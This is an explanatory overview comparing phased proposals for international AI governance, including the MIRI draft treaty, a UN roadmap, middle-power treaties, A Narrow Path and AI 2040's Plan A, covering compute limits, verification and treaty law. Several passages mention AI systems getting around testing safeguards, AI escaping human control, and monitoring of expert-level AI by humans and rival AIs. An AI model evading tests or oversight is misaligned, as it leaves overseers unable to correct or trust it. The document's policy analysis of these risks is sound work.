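# Phased roadmaps for international AI governance: how proposals order voluntary commitments, binding limits and institutions

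## What a phased roadmap is and what kinds of commitment it orders

In international AI governance, a phased roadmap is a proposal that arranges commitments by states and companies in successive stages, with a date or condition for moving from one to the next. The early stages usually involve light commitments, such as governments exchanging information and companies making public pledges. Later stages restrict what anyone may build, and at some point the plan creates a body to check compliance. Arms control agreements often developed in such steps, and writers on AI have adopted this pattern.

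A roadmap differs from a list of recommendations because it puts measures in order and sets a condition for moving from one stage to the next. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains both a list and a roadmap. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and its main text is a draft treaty. One appendix lists things governments could do now, such as tracking AI chips, setting up hotlines between American and Chinese officials and funding research on how to test AI models. A government could do just one of these, or several in any order. Another appendix arranges similar measures in six stages. The United States and China first issue a joint declaration, then make confidential disclosures, and then negotiate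 limits and test ways of checking them. The treaty takes effect only in the fourth stage. The last two stages use the time gained to solve the safety problems and then build superintelligence safely.

Scher and colleagues present this as a hypothetical scenario that moves forward as political will grows. That condition is too vague for anyone to tell when the second stage should end. The vaguer such conditions are, the more a roadmap resembles a list in a preferred order.

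### What the limits would apply to

Superintelligence means AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, but the draft treaty's working definition is any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors cannot measure either property in a system that does not exist yet, so the draft regulates something they can count.

Training sets a model's internal parameters by running an enormous number of calculations over data. Training compute is the number of those calculations, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which rules apply. Under the draft, a developer would need approval and monitoring to train a model with more than 10²² FLOP, and could not train one with more than 10²⁴, a trillion trillion operations. The upper threshold is low, at about a quarter of the compute used to train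 DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025.

Compute thresholds become less effective as researchers find better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 10²³ in two years. In a little over four years, it would fall below 10²² FLOP, the level under which training is not monitored. For this reason, the draft also restricts research on algorithms, though its drafters concede that doing so is normally a bad idea.

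The problem gets worse with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little human work. Scher and colleagues want their halt in place before any AI can do this, because faster progress in algorithms could make up for limits on hardware. Pacing is a milder remedy that slows AI development near a dangerous capability without stopping it everywhere now. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing would let work on preventing the risks keep up with the technology.

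Verification is how parties check that others are keeping an agreement. For AI, it would rely largely on hardware. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so inspectors could locate existing chips, track new ones through a concentrated supply chain and monitor how data centres use them. The draft would forbid anyone to keep, outside monitored sites, more computing power than 16 H100s provide. The H100 is a widely used AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

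### Why advocates want states to act together

Advocates of international agreements think a government or company that adopted limits alone would achieve little. Amodei describes a "race to the bottom" in which commercial incentives make the risks more acute, and worries that declining to build AI may leave it to authoritarian powers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They estimate that if the two countries paused together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

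The same competition also makes an agreement harder to reach. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that major powers and leading companies, each competing with their counterparts, have strong incentives to resist global rules. Some people also doubt that states need a new agreement. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, describes an alternative in which a powerful country regulates at home and relies on export controls, or on foreign companies adjusting to its rules, to spread the effect abroad.

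### From a pledge to an agency

The weakest commitment in law is a unilateral pledge. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic announced in late November 2026 that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to work on improving the next one. This is a voluntary commitment, meaning a public pledge by a company or state that creates no legal duty, so Anthropic can drop it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out such voluntary actions alongside principles for legislation, and proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Most pledges by governments are also voluntary in this sense, with exceptions such as Egypt's 1957 declaration on the Suez Canal, which counted as an international engagement although Egypt issued it alone (United Nations Treaty Collection, *Treaty Reference Guide*).

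A joint declaration is a single text that several states endorse. Governments often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they intend no legal obligation, as they did at Rio in 1992 and, on AI, at Bletchley Park in 2023. But a declaration can still be a treaty. The 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong is one because Britain and China meant it to bind them.

An exchange of information requires more, because the parties have to keep doing it and each can notice when the other stops. In the second stage of the plan by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would tell each other every year, in confidence, what their most consequential AI systems are for, what hardware they run on and where the data centres are. They would also give notice before very large training runs. Such an exchange can rest on a treaty or only on an understanding between officials.

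Roadmaps move into binding law with the framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and procedures and leaves specific obligations to later agreements. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) cites the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which created legal obligations but expressed most of them in general terms. The specific obligations come in a protocol, a later treaty attached to the convention, such as the Montreal Protocol of 1987. According to a legal paper from the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), a protocol has its own rules on joining and leaving, and parties to the convention need not accept it. A state can therefore stay at the convention stage indefinitely.

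A treaty with verification gives its parties the right to check on one another. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can request an inspection of any place under another party's control. Scher and colleagues propose an AI treaty with inspections modeled on these. A suspected state would have 24 hours to open a site after the treaty's council called for an inspection, and no state would face more than twenty such inspections a year.

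The strongest form is an agency with powers of its own. Abbott and colleagues use the term delegation for states giving third parties the authority to interpret and apply the rules, resolve disputes and possibly make further rules. The technical body in the draft AI treaty could change definitions and inspection methods, but a council with the United States and China as its first members could veto the changes. Many international institutions have far less authority. *International AI Institutions* includes among its seven models panels that only assess the science and forums where governments only talk, so a plan can create an institution early without delegating much authority to it.

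This ranking is rough. Abbott and colleagues treat legal obligation, precision and delegation as separate scales, and an agreement can score high on one and low on another. For example, the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority.

### How a treaty comes to bind

Suppose forty states negotiate a Training Limits Treaty that bans training runs above a compute threshold. Under its last article, the treaty takes effect 90 days after twenty states, including the United States and China, have ratified it. The negotiating conference then adopts the text, which settles the wording but does not yet bind any state.

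A country such as Brazil might then sign the treaty. If the treaty requires ratification, signing only shows willingness to continue the treaty-making process. But according to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, it does oblige the country to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Rushing to complete record-sized training runs in the months after signing would arguably breach that duty.

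Brazil consents to be bound by a treaty by ratifying it. After signing, the government has time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. It then deposits a document of ratification with the treaty's depositary, often the UN Secretary-General. Brazil may attach a reservation exempting itself from a provision, unless the treaty prohibits reservations or this one would undercut the treaty's purpose.

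Entry into force is the moment a treaty begins to bind. If twenty-five states ratify the invented treaty but China does not, it does not enter into force, because its last article requires China's ratification. Drafters use such clauses to protect early joiners from carrying the burden alone, but the clauses also allow one holdout to block everyone. The Paris Agreement on climate change had a looser version, requiring 55 states that together produced 55% of global emissions. Once the conditions are met, the treaty binds only the states that have consented. Other states can join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

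How a state can withdraw from a treaty depends on the treaty's text. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year. Scher and colleagues also chose a year, and they would require a departing state to give up or disable its large chip clusters first. Under the law-of-treaties articles reproduced by AALCO, an Asian-African legal organisation, a treaty does not end merely because membership falls below the number needed to start it, so the Training Limits Treaty would still bind its remaining members if only fifteen were left. A treaty of "unlimited duration" may not last. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles had that term, but the United States left it in 2019, citing Russian violations.

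### Binding and strict are different properties

A binding limit is a restriction that a state is legally required to observe once it has joined the agreement. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, separates three things that people tend to conflate: whether an agreement is legally binding, how much change it requires, and what monitoring it provides for. Some binding agreements require almost no change. The 2002 arms treaty between the United States and Russia put into law reductions that Presidents Bush and Putin had already announced. *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness* recounts that Russia had made large cuts in greenhouse gas emissions before it promised any, because the Kyoto Protocol measured cuts against 1990 levels, before the Soviet economy collapsed.

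A treaty can also leave its central targets non-binding. Parties to the Paris Agreement, for example, have no obligation to achieve the emission targets they set for themselves, according to a note in the United Nations legal library. Whether a treaty provision is binding depends largely on its verb, since "shall" generally creates a duty and "should" a recommendation. Bodansky (2016), in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, recalls that the last issue the negotiators settled in Paris was a mistaken "shall" where they had meant "should".

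A text with no legal force can still have considerable effect. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 created no legal obligations, but its regular review conferences drew attention to human rights in the Soviet bloc and gave campaigners there something to organise around. Bodansky, in the Carnegie Council's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* (2015), counts it among the most successful human rights instruments. In AI, a company that made a non-binding pledge never to train a model above 10²⁴ FLOP would have to stop developing frontier models, whereas a binding treaty that banned training above 10³⁰ FLOP would not stop anyone today.

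Making an agreement binding can make it less strict. According to Bodansky's Carnegie Council article, a regime's effectiveness depends on ambition, participation and compliance. Legal force probably improves compliance, but it may also lead governments to promise less or not to join. The United States stayed out of Kyoto partly because the targets were binding and the Senate would not have consented. No one has established the net effect, because a fair test would have to vary the legal form while holding everything else constant. A plan that moves from pledges to treaties therefore does not necessarily become more demanding.

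### The three choices on which roadmaps differ

Roadmaps differ in what they put first. The Carnegie Endowment expects non-binding declarations to lead, because treaties on many AI issues will be out of reach in the short and medium term. The argument for starting with a halt is that dangerous systems may appear while governments are still building trust. Scher and colleagues weigh both concerns. They offer a gradual route because the will for a full agreement is missing, but they also argue that once a dangerous model exists, governments will have to control its use as well as the training of new ones.

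Roadmaps also differ on who joins first. A plan can start with the United States and China, where most frontier development happens, and add other countries later. It can also start with a small group of like-minded states that can move quickly, or with all United Nations members, which is slower but leaves out fewer countries. Some arrangements would also let companies participate.

The remaining choice is the trigger, meaning the date, event, measurement or decision that moves a plan to its next stage. The trigger could be a calendar deadline, a serious accident, or a test result showing that a model has a dangerous ability. If it is a political decision, governments must choose at every step whether to move on. An entry-into-force clause is more exact because anyone can count the ratifications, but it still depends on governments choosing to ratify.

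## Proposals that build up gradually from transparency to binding limits

Gradual roadmaps start with easier commitments and leave the more demanding ones until governments have some practice dealing with each other. The six-stage pathway that Scher and colleagues attach to their draft treaty has the widest range, from a first declaration to the building of safe superintelligence. They stress that they are not recommending it, and base it on how states have agreed to transparency and confidence-building measures in the past. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has also described it more favorably. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents a shortened version as "a plausible path to adoption", and in another post a member of MIRI's governance team refers to "our recommended rollout phases".

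### The six stages of the MIRI pathway

In the first stage, the American and Chinese heads of state issue a joint declaration. They promise to avoid certain uses of AI, and not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, healthcare networks and election systems. The declaration would build on a 2024 understanding between the two countries that restricts AI control over nuclear weapons. Each government also starts to track AI chips and research at home, declares some of the results and begins early work on verification. These steps don't have to create a legal duty between the two countries, although a government would probably need domestic rules to make companies report their chips.

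The second stage, which is still voluntary, adds regular contact. Secure channels connect senior AI and cybersecurity officials, so that neither side mistakes a sudden advance for preparation for an attack. The yearly confidential disclosures begin, leaving out algorithms and model parameters, and each country warns the other before major training runs and deployments. The warnings apply only above an agreed threshold, so the two governments would have to agree on how to measure these activities well before they banned any of them. Other countries can take part by reporting how many data centres and large models they have.

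The third stage consists mostly of negotiation, although Scher and colleagues describe it as a move to "structured commitments and verified limitations". The two governments discuss a ban on training above the draft's upper compute threshold, the transfer of chips to monitored sites, supervision of chip production and restrictions on research. Meanwhile, they test ways of checking how chips are used, and other countries make their own safety commitments. A government could leave these talks without breaking any agreement, unless it had already put one of its commitments into a treaty.

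The pathway builds trust gradually but introduces all its binding limits at once, in the fourth stage. The United States and China go from exchanging reports and running tests to a binding commitment to each other to ban large training runs, admit inspectors and control what their researchers may study. The pathway has no earlier treaty on a single easy subject, and it doesn't set a high threshold first and lower it later.

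The early stages help countries prepare for this step. Under the treaty, each country has to find every large cluster of AI chips on its territory and convince the others that it has hidden none. Scher and colleagues want governments to use their intelligence services and voluntary exchanges to learn about each other's data centres before the treaty enters into force, because suspicion of secret sites could otherwise cause the treaty to fail. A government that started tracking the chip trade in the first stage could check a rival's declaration against its own records.

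In the fifth stage the limits stay in force while researchers work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Governments meanwhile prepare for economic disruption, misuse and concentration of power. Scher and colleagues think the halt could last decades. The sixth stage, in which "the world implements the solutions", is a single bullet point and includes no test for deciding when superintelligence has become safe to build. Since the treaty bans building it, the parties would first have to amend the treaty, and under the draft either the United States or China could block an amendment.

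The pathway has no dates, but Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes monitoring harder because chips may spread, more countries may learn to make them, and AI may speed up its own development. A long second stage could therefore undermine the fourth.

### A United Nations process with a calendar

*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) starts with every country in the United Nations instead of two. Camelli and de Mooij, who work at New York University's Center on International Cooperation, wrote it for the Global Dialogue, a forum that the General Assembly set up in August 2025. The forum meets for two days a year to exchange views, has no mandate to draft treaties, and received no new money from the UN's regular budget.

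Camelli and de Mooij want the Dialogue to produce one document, a Global AI Governance Roadmap, over 24 months:

- **Months 0 to 6:** governments consult, map existing initiatives and endorse the document's outline.
- **Months 6 to 18:** they hold thematic meetings, using technical briefs from a new UN scientific panel on matters such as safety thresholds and testing methods.
- **Months 18 to 24:** they negotiate a draft, revise it after regional consultations and submit it to the General Assembly.

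If the process started in January 2026, when the proposal appeared, it would end in January 2028. The Dialogue's first two meetings, scheduled for July 2026 and May 2027, fall within that period.

The document would have six annexes. The annex on frontier AI covers a common way of testing models, shared risk categories and thresholds for disclosure. The others deal with information integrity, access to computing power, governments' own use of AI, compatibility between national rules, and the division of labour among international bodies. In the minimum version, Camelli and de Mooij describe all six as "frameworks rather than binding obligations". They also want the information integrity annex to set "enforceable expectations" for platforms and states, which is hard to reconcile with a non-binding document. Their end point on frontier AI is close to the second stage of the MIRI pathway, but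 with many more countries taking part.

Camelli and de Mooij argue for the UN mainly on grounds of legitimacy. American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, while 118 countries take no part in existing international initiatives on AI governance. They argue that rules written by the leading countries alone would reflect those countries' power. They add that cooperation on climate change, migration and pandemic preparedness advanced only when governments combined scattered initiatives into one framework. The agreements they cite support having a single document, but don't show that it will lead to binding limits, because the Paris Agreement is a treaty and the UN's migration compact is not.

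### A narrow treaty with voluntary cooperation around it

In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, published by the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, Stauffacher (2026) tries to make a binding treaty acceptable by keeping it narrow. The paper divides AI governance into three layers. The binding core covers only loss of human control over the most advanced systems and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. The second layer is voluntary technical cooperation, such as shared testing methods and common formats for reporting incidents. Everything else, from content rules to industrial policy, stays with national governments.

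Stauffacher puts the layers in order, though without presenting them as stages. Governments should build the voluntary layer now, through bodies such as the OECD and the network of AI safety institutes, without waiting for the treaty. They would then negotiate the core in the UN's Global Dialogue, which would need a wider mandate than the one Camelli and de Mooij describe. Stauffacher sets no deadline but warns that frontier AI may not stay concentrated in identifiable data centres for long.

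The core would apply only to systems that exceeded a training compute threshold and showed abilities well beyond the previous state of the art. The threshold would be between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, 100 to 1,000 times the level at which the MIRI draft would ban training. Stauffacher concedes that any fixed number becomes a weaker guide to capability as algorithms improve, and wants the UN's scientific panel to review the threshold on a fixed schedule. Because a system would have to meet both conditions, a dangerous model trained with less compute would fall outside the treaty. Stauffacher is much more specific about which systems the core covers than about what their developers would have to do.

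This design is modeled on banking regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators agreed on extra capital requirements and tighter supervision for banks whose failure could endanger the global system, and left most other banking rules to national governments. This is a good precedent for a narrow scope but a weaker one for a binding treaty, because the standards, which are set by an international committee, have no legal force until each country puts them into its own law.

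Stauffacher thinks most countries will reject any binding core unless the same bargain gives them access to AI, because the treaty would otherwise look like an attempt by countries that already have the technology to keep others out. The offer would include help with adapting open models to local languages and needs, shared regional computing centres, and public funding for open models such as Switzerland's Apertus. Countries that rely on foreign data centres also have a security reason to want this. Stauffacher reports that strikes on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict.

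This bargain resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which paired restrictions with a promise to share peaceful technology. As Stauffacher acknowledges, many countries in the Global South think the nuclear powers never fully kept that promise. Sharing open models also works against the AI treaty's purpose, because anyone can run them on their own hardware, and the more capable they become, the harder they are to supervise.

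### Starting without the United States and China

The MIRI pathway cannot begin until the US and Chinese governments both want it to. In other plans, "middle powers" act first. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that scholars have not agreed on a definition of the term, and uses it for advanced economies outside the United States and China.

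On the forum LessWrong, eva b presents a plan for middle powers to prevent anyone, including the superpowers, from developing superintelligence. The post argues that middle powers cannot win a race to superintelligence or individually stop one, so their default is to ally with a superpower and hope that it respects their sovereignty after it wins, which eva b calls the "Vassal's Wager". The plan instead proposes a treaty among middle powers that takes effect once its members account for at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. A fifth of the world's population is over 1.6 billion people, so the members would have to include India or several other very populous countries, as well as rich ones.

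Once in force, the treaty would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. Members would agree in advance on red lines for AI research and on a penalty for crossing each one. The penalties would rise from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and full economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. They would all act together so that no single country faced the retaliation alone. A superpower could escape the penalties by joining a system of verified limits, such as the one in the MIRI draft. The plan therefore reverses the usual order by starting with binding law and then gradually increasing membership and pressure.

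*A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) proposes that the European Union start by bringing together the major states, AI companies, researchers and civil society groups to found an organisation whose sole purpose is to prevent a global catastrophe caused by AI. Its founding treaty would commit members to transparency and cooperation but leave out human rights and other values on which governments disagree. Members could add optional protocols on other subjects later. For enforcement, Bayer suggests a central register of the software interfaces through which advanced AI connects to other programs. Developers who broke the rules could lose access, although Bayer accepts that a superintelligent system could still have considerable influence through people.

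*Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access* (Bello, 2026) proposes a smaller first step. The most capable models are often unreleased, and Bello wants Canada and the EU to use a summit in Montreal to jointly demand visibility into them. This would give middle powers some of the information that the MIRI pathway initially reserves for the United States and China.

| Plan | First step | First binding step | Founding members | Stated dates | End state |
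|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Joint declaration and domestic tracking of chips | Full treaty in stage four | United States and China | None | Safe superintelligence |
| Camelli and de Mooij | Consultations on an outline | None | All UN members | 24 months, with meetings in July 2026 and May 2027 | One UN document with six annexes |
| Stauffacher | Shared testing and incident reporting | Treaty on extreme risks | All states, through the UN | None | Narrow treaty, voluntary cooperation, national discretion |
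| eva b | Treaty among middle powers | The same treaty, at 20% of world GDP and population | Middle powers | None | Verified worldwide ban on superintelligence |
| Bayer | EU convenes states and companies | Treaty on catastrophic risk | Major states and companies, led by the EU | None | Organisation with optional protocols |

### Why a contented state would go further

At the second stage of the MIRI pathway, the United States would get warning of large Chinese training runs, a line to the right officials in Beijing and a yearly report on China's most important systems, while giving up little in return. At the next stage, it would have to negotiate giving up models of a size its companies already build. Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks, including the loss of the American lead, the risk that inspectors learn secrets, and harm to industry and financial markets. A government could reasonably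 decide to stay at the second stage. The disclosures might even encourage that decision if they showed that China was far behind.

Testing verification in the third stage lets a government that wants limits but expects its rival to cheat see whether inspectors would catch the cheating. It does not help persuade a government that trusts the inspections but still prefers to keep training.

Scher and colleagues rely on that government changing its mind. Leaders who came to believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone would no longer want to win the race to it. Leaders who doubted this might still support a halt to prevent mass unemployment or the misuse of powerful AI. MIRI lists several things that could prompt rapid action, including a crisis or near miss, public pressure, and a better understanding of the dangers among policymakers. The pathway's early stages can prepare governments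 to act quickly, and the exchanges in its second stage might improve policymakers' understanding. But a crisis, near miss or public pressure would have to come from outside the pathway.

MIRI has a fuller answer for countries that hesitate to join later. Its post on holdouts proposes offering them use of the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes and help with the cost of monitoring. Countries that stay out would lose access to advanced chips and face import bans on their AI services. These incentives could be strong because the coalition and its allies would control most of the chip supply chain. But they depend on the United States and China having already agreed, so they give those two countries no reason to leave the second stage.

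Camelli and de Mooij largely avoid the problem, because their process ends before anyone has to accept a binding limit. Their calendar sets deadlines for drafts, and they keep the first meeting's aims modest partly to reassure the major powers. A state that wants transparency but not binding limits could support the whole plan.

Stauffacher's access bargain gives countries without frontier AI a reason to accept the treaty. The leading countries would accept limits and help pay for everyone else's access. In return, they would get wide participation and rules that treat American, Chinese and open models alike. Stauffacher thinks this equal treatment makes the rules negotiable between rivals. It removes one objection, but a government that believes it is ahead may still object to any limit.

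Of these plans, only eva b's would penalise a superpower for failing to act. It works best early, as eva b recognises, because a government that expects to have superintelligence within a few years, and a decisive advantage with it, might accept even complete economic isolation until then. The United States could also press members one at a time, offering each a reason to leave, and the first version of the plan had no remedy for this. Heavy penalties for defectors might help, but they would also make countries more wary of joining.

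Bayer and MIRI disagree about when governments are most likely to accept limits. Bayer argues that compromise seems easier while the danger is distant, since nobody has to give up anything they expect to use soon. MIRI expects governments to act when the danger feels close. The period Bayer describes may already be ending. In September 2026, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* reported that AI systems had recently gotten around testing safeguards. If MIRI is right, fear could push governments past the second stage, but they might have very little time to negotiate the third. This is why Scher and colleagues want a complete treaty text ready before political leaders ask for one.

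## Proposals that begin with a halt or an emergency deal

Other plans would stop or slow AI development first and build trust and permanent institutions later, because their authors fear a gradual process would finish too late.

### A Narrow Path: national bans first

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to keep advanced AI under human control, published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. In the plan's Phase 0, Safety, countries immediately adopt laws and policies and set up institutions to stop anyone from developing AI that people cannot control. ControlAI intends these measures to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1, Stability, international institutions keep rivalry between states and secret AI development from undoing the measures. In Phase 2, Flourishing, researchers learn how to measure intelligence and build AI that is safe by design, so that humanity can have very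 powerful AI and remain in charge of it.

This order follows from ControlAI's view that nobody knows how to control AI far more powerful than humans. If that is right, a first stage that only gathers information leaves the danger in place. The plan therefore calls on countries to begin Phase 0 without waiting for a trigger. Phase 2 starts only once the ban is working and the international system is stable.

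Phase 0 is supposed to stop everyone from building superintelligence through measures that each country adopts for itself. But a ban in one country does not bind companies in another, which could soon catch up. Phase 0 can last 20 years only if all the countries able to build superintelligence adopt it at about the same time, and that would take much of the coordination that the plan leaves to Phase 1.

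ControlAI still wanted a ban in June 2026. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), by the group's founder and chief executive, is more specific about who should go first. Miotti proposes that the United States prohibit superintelligence at home, adopt a policy of preventing it everywhere, and negotiate an international prohibition. If a non-member tried to build it, members would respond with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. This keeps the national ban first but moves the international agreement earlier, so the two are closer to a single campaign than to separate phases.

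Miotti thinks such a ban is enforceable because advanced AI depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, NVIDIA in the United States designs most of them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines needed to make them. Large data centres are also hard to hide. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to track the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

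But Miotti also warns that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years. That is a good reason to act soon, but it also means that a 20-year ban could become unenforceable long before it ends. The MIRI draft treaty addresses this problem by restricting research on algorithms, whereas Miotti's article offers no equivalent measure.

The article also compares the ban with nuclear non-proliferation, which many people once thought politically unachievable, and notes that no country has used a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their weapons, whereas this ban would require the leading countries to give up something they are trying to build.

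### The Scramble: an interim deal within weeks

The Scramble is a 2026 forum post about what an American president would do if convinced that superintelligence might soon escape human control. Its author expects the moment to feel like the thirteen-day Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, in which about fifteen people made the key decisions with incomplete information and great uncertainty about Soviet intentions. The author thinks a frightened president will not wait for an agreement like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took three years to negotiate and two more to put into effect. Agreements of that kind need hundreds of technical experts to settle the definitions.

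The plan begins with two to four weeks of emergency decisions, the "scramble" of the title. These produce an interim deal, meant to give governments about three months to prepare a durable agreement that brings in other countries and, in the United States, probably Congress. Safe superintelligence comes last, if people want it and have learned how to build it.

The interim deal would pace AI development by preventing unconstrained recursive self-improvement, probably through strict requirements on the largest data centres. The author opposes stopping now, mainly because there is no political will for it. The author is glad that nobody paused AI between 2022 and 2025, because the models of those years were useful and researchers learned a lot from them about how such systems behave.

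American companies would sign a Pacing Charter stating what they will not do and how they will check on one another. Signing would be voluntary, although the government could offer rewards or apply pressure. The plan still includes a pledge, but companies would make it during a crisis, at about the same time as governments were negotiating limits.

The United States could start the pause before China agreed to join. The author thinks Chinese companies are about six months behind American ones, but would need 10 to 14 months to reach the point at which the Americans stopped, because they could no longer learn from new American models. On these figures, the United States could pause alone for three months and still be ahead. The author nevertheless wants China to join early, because a longer pause would use up the lead.

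Governments would check compliance with the spies, satellites, inspectors and export records they already trust. The author therefore concludes, more contentiously, that much current research on verification can wait. Fewer than 100 people work full-time on verifying frontier AI, and the author would not be surprised if a crisis multiplied that number by a hundred or a thousand. Work on cryptographic proofs of how a company trained a model, or on tamper-resistant monitoring hardware, would then progress much faster. Before a crisis, the author argues, people should prepare simpler tools, such as inspection procedures and thermal imaging of data centres, and draft the memo the president will need.

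This advice is sensible for the first few weeks but less convincing after that, because the comparison with the Cuban missile crisis fits the speed of the decisions better than the problem of checking that they are carried out. American photographs revealed the missile sites and could also show the Soviet Union removing them. A satellite can show that a data centre exists, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

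*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that inspectors could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years, if governments made a serious effort. One scheme would require special hardware in the data centres and a separate facility that both sides trust to run confidential computations. A three-month interim deal would end long before such verification was ready. Governments would have to keep renewing it, or begin the durable agreement by relying on the same spies and satellites. The author hopes that emergency spending and help from AI will shorten the wait. Research done beforehand would also shorten it.

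### Plan A: a deal in 2029 and superintelligence in 2040

The most detailed of these plans is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. The project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, described a race to superintelligence that ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *Plan A* is a story about what governments should do instead. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of its text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the story assumes the American government makes only good decisions. Other countries behave as the authors think they really would, including by cheating when that benefits them.

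In the story, AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the new administration reaches a deal with China. Both countries declare their computing hardware and stop training new models while they negotiate the details. Companies can keep running the models they already have. The two governments then take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing chips through sales records, and move them to licensed data centres that the other country can audit. Alexander reports the project's estimate that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare.

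Training then resumes under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. The later stages have dates:

| Year | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| Early 2030s | Companies train more capable models under the shared ceiling |
| 2032 | Production of robots and computing power may grow no more than fourfold a year, and the United States may have at most 80 million robots |
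| 2033 | American output is growing by just over 80% a year, a rate that lasts until 2039 |
| About 2035 | Training pauses when AI matches top human experts at almost every task |
| 2037 | Lie detection becomes reliable for both AI systems and people |
| 2038 | Researchers can program an AI's goals directly |
| 2040 | Governments give trusted AI systems control over matters such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows |

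The authors expect that without the deal superintelligence would arrive in 2030. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that they want the change to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The plan centres on a pause in about 2035, during which vast numbers of expert-level AI systems would spend several years working on alignment in guarded data centres, watched by people and by AI systems from other companies and countries. The authors think these measures could contain AI at the level of human experts, but not superintelligence.

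They also have reasons for not waiting much longer. Agreements break down. The strategic arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted about three decades before Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023. According to Alexander, the project also calculates that a secret programme using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors might miss would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage, so a much longer deal would give it time to succeed. Finally, chips and algorithms keep improving, and eventually a small laboratory could train a dangerous model.

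The dates get less reliable further down the table, because each depends on inventions that don't exist yet. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review on LessWrong, gives about a 70% chance that reliable lie detection will arrive in time. It also predicts that the cap on robots will be the hardest part to negotiate. An equal limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would reject a limit based on how many robots each country already has.

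### Whether the deal suits either side

The sharpest objection is to the 2029 bargain. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that both countries could fear uncontrolled AI and still be unable to agree on who should be ahead. The plan attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. But China would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Better monitoring does not resolve this, because detecting cheating doesn't make either side content with its share.

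The authors reply that each country would otherwise face something worse. China is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The United States is ahead, but its own AI might turn on it. Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author, contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons, which a government can control and a president could hardly use to become a dictator at home. Superintelligence could be uncontrollable, and if someone did control it, they might no longer need voters. On this view, many Americans should want to give up the lead for their own protection.

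This reply would not persuade a president who expects to keep control of American AI and so sees the deal mainly as a gift to a rival. The plan assumes the president is already alarmed. It also assumes that better information will give Chinese leaders the urgency they now lack. Friedman points out that they might understand the risk and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to an arrangement that exposes their research and limits their military.

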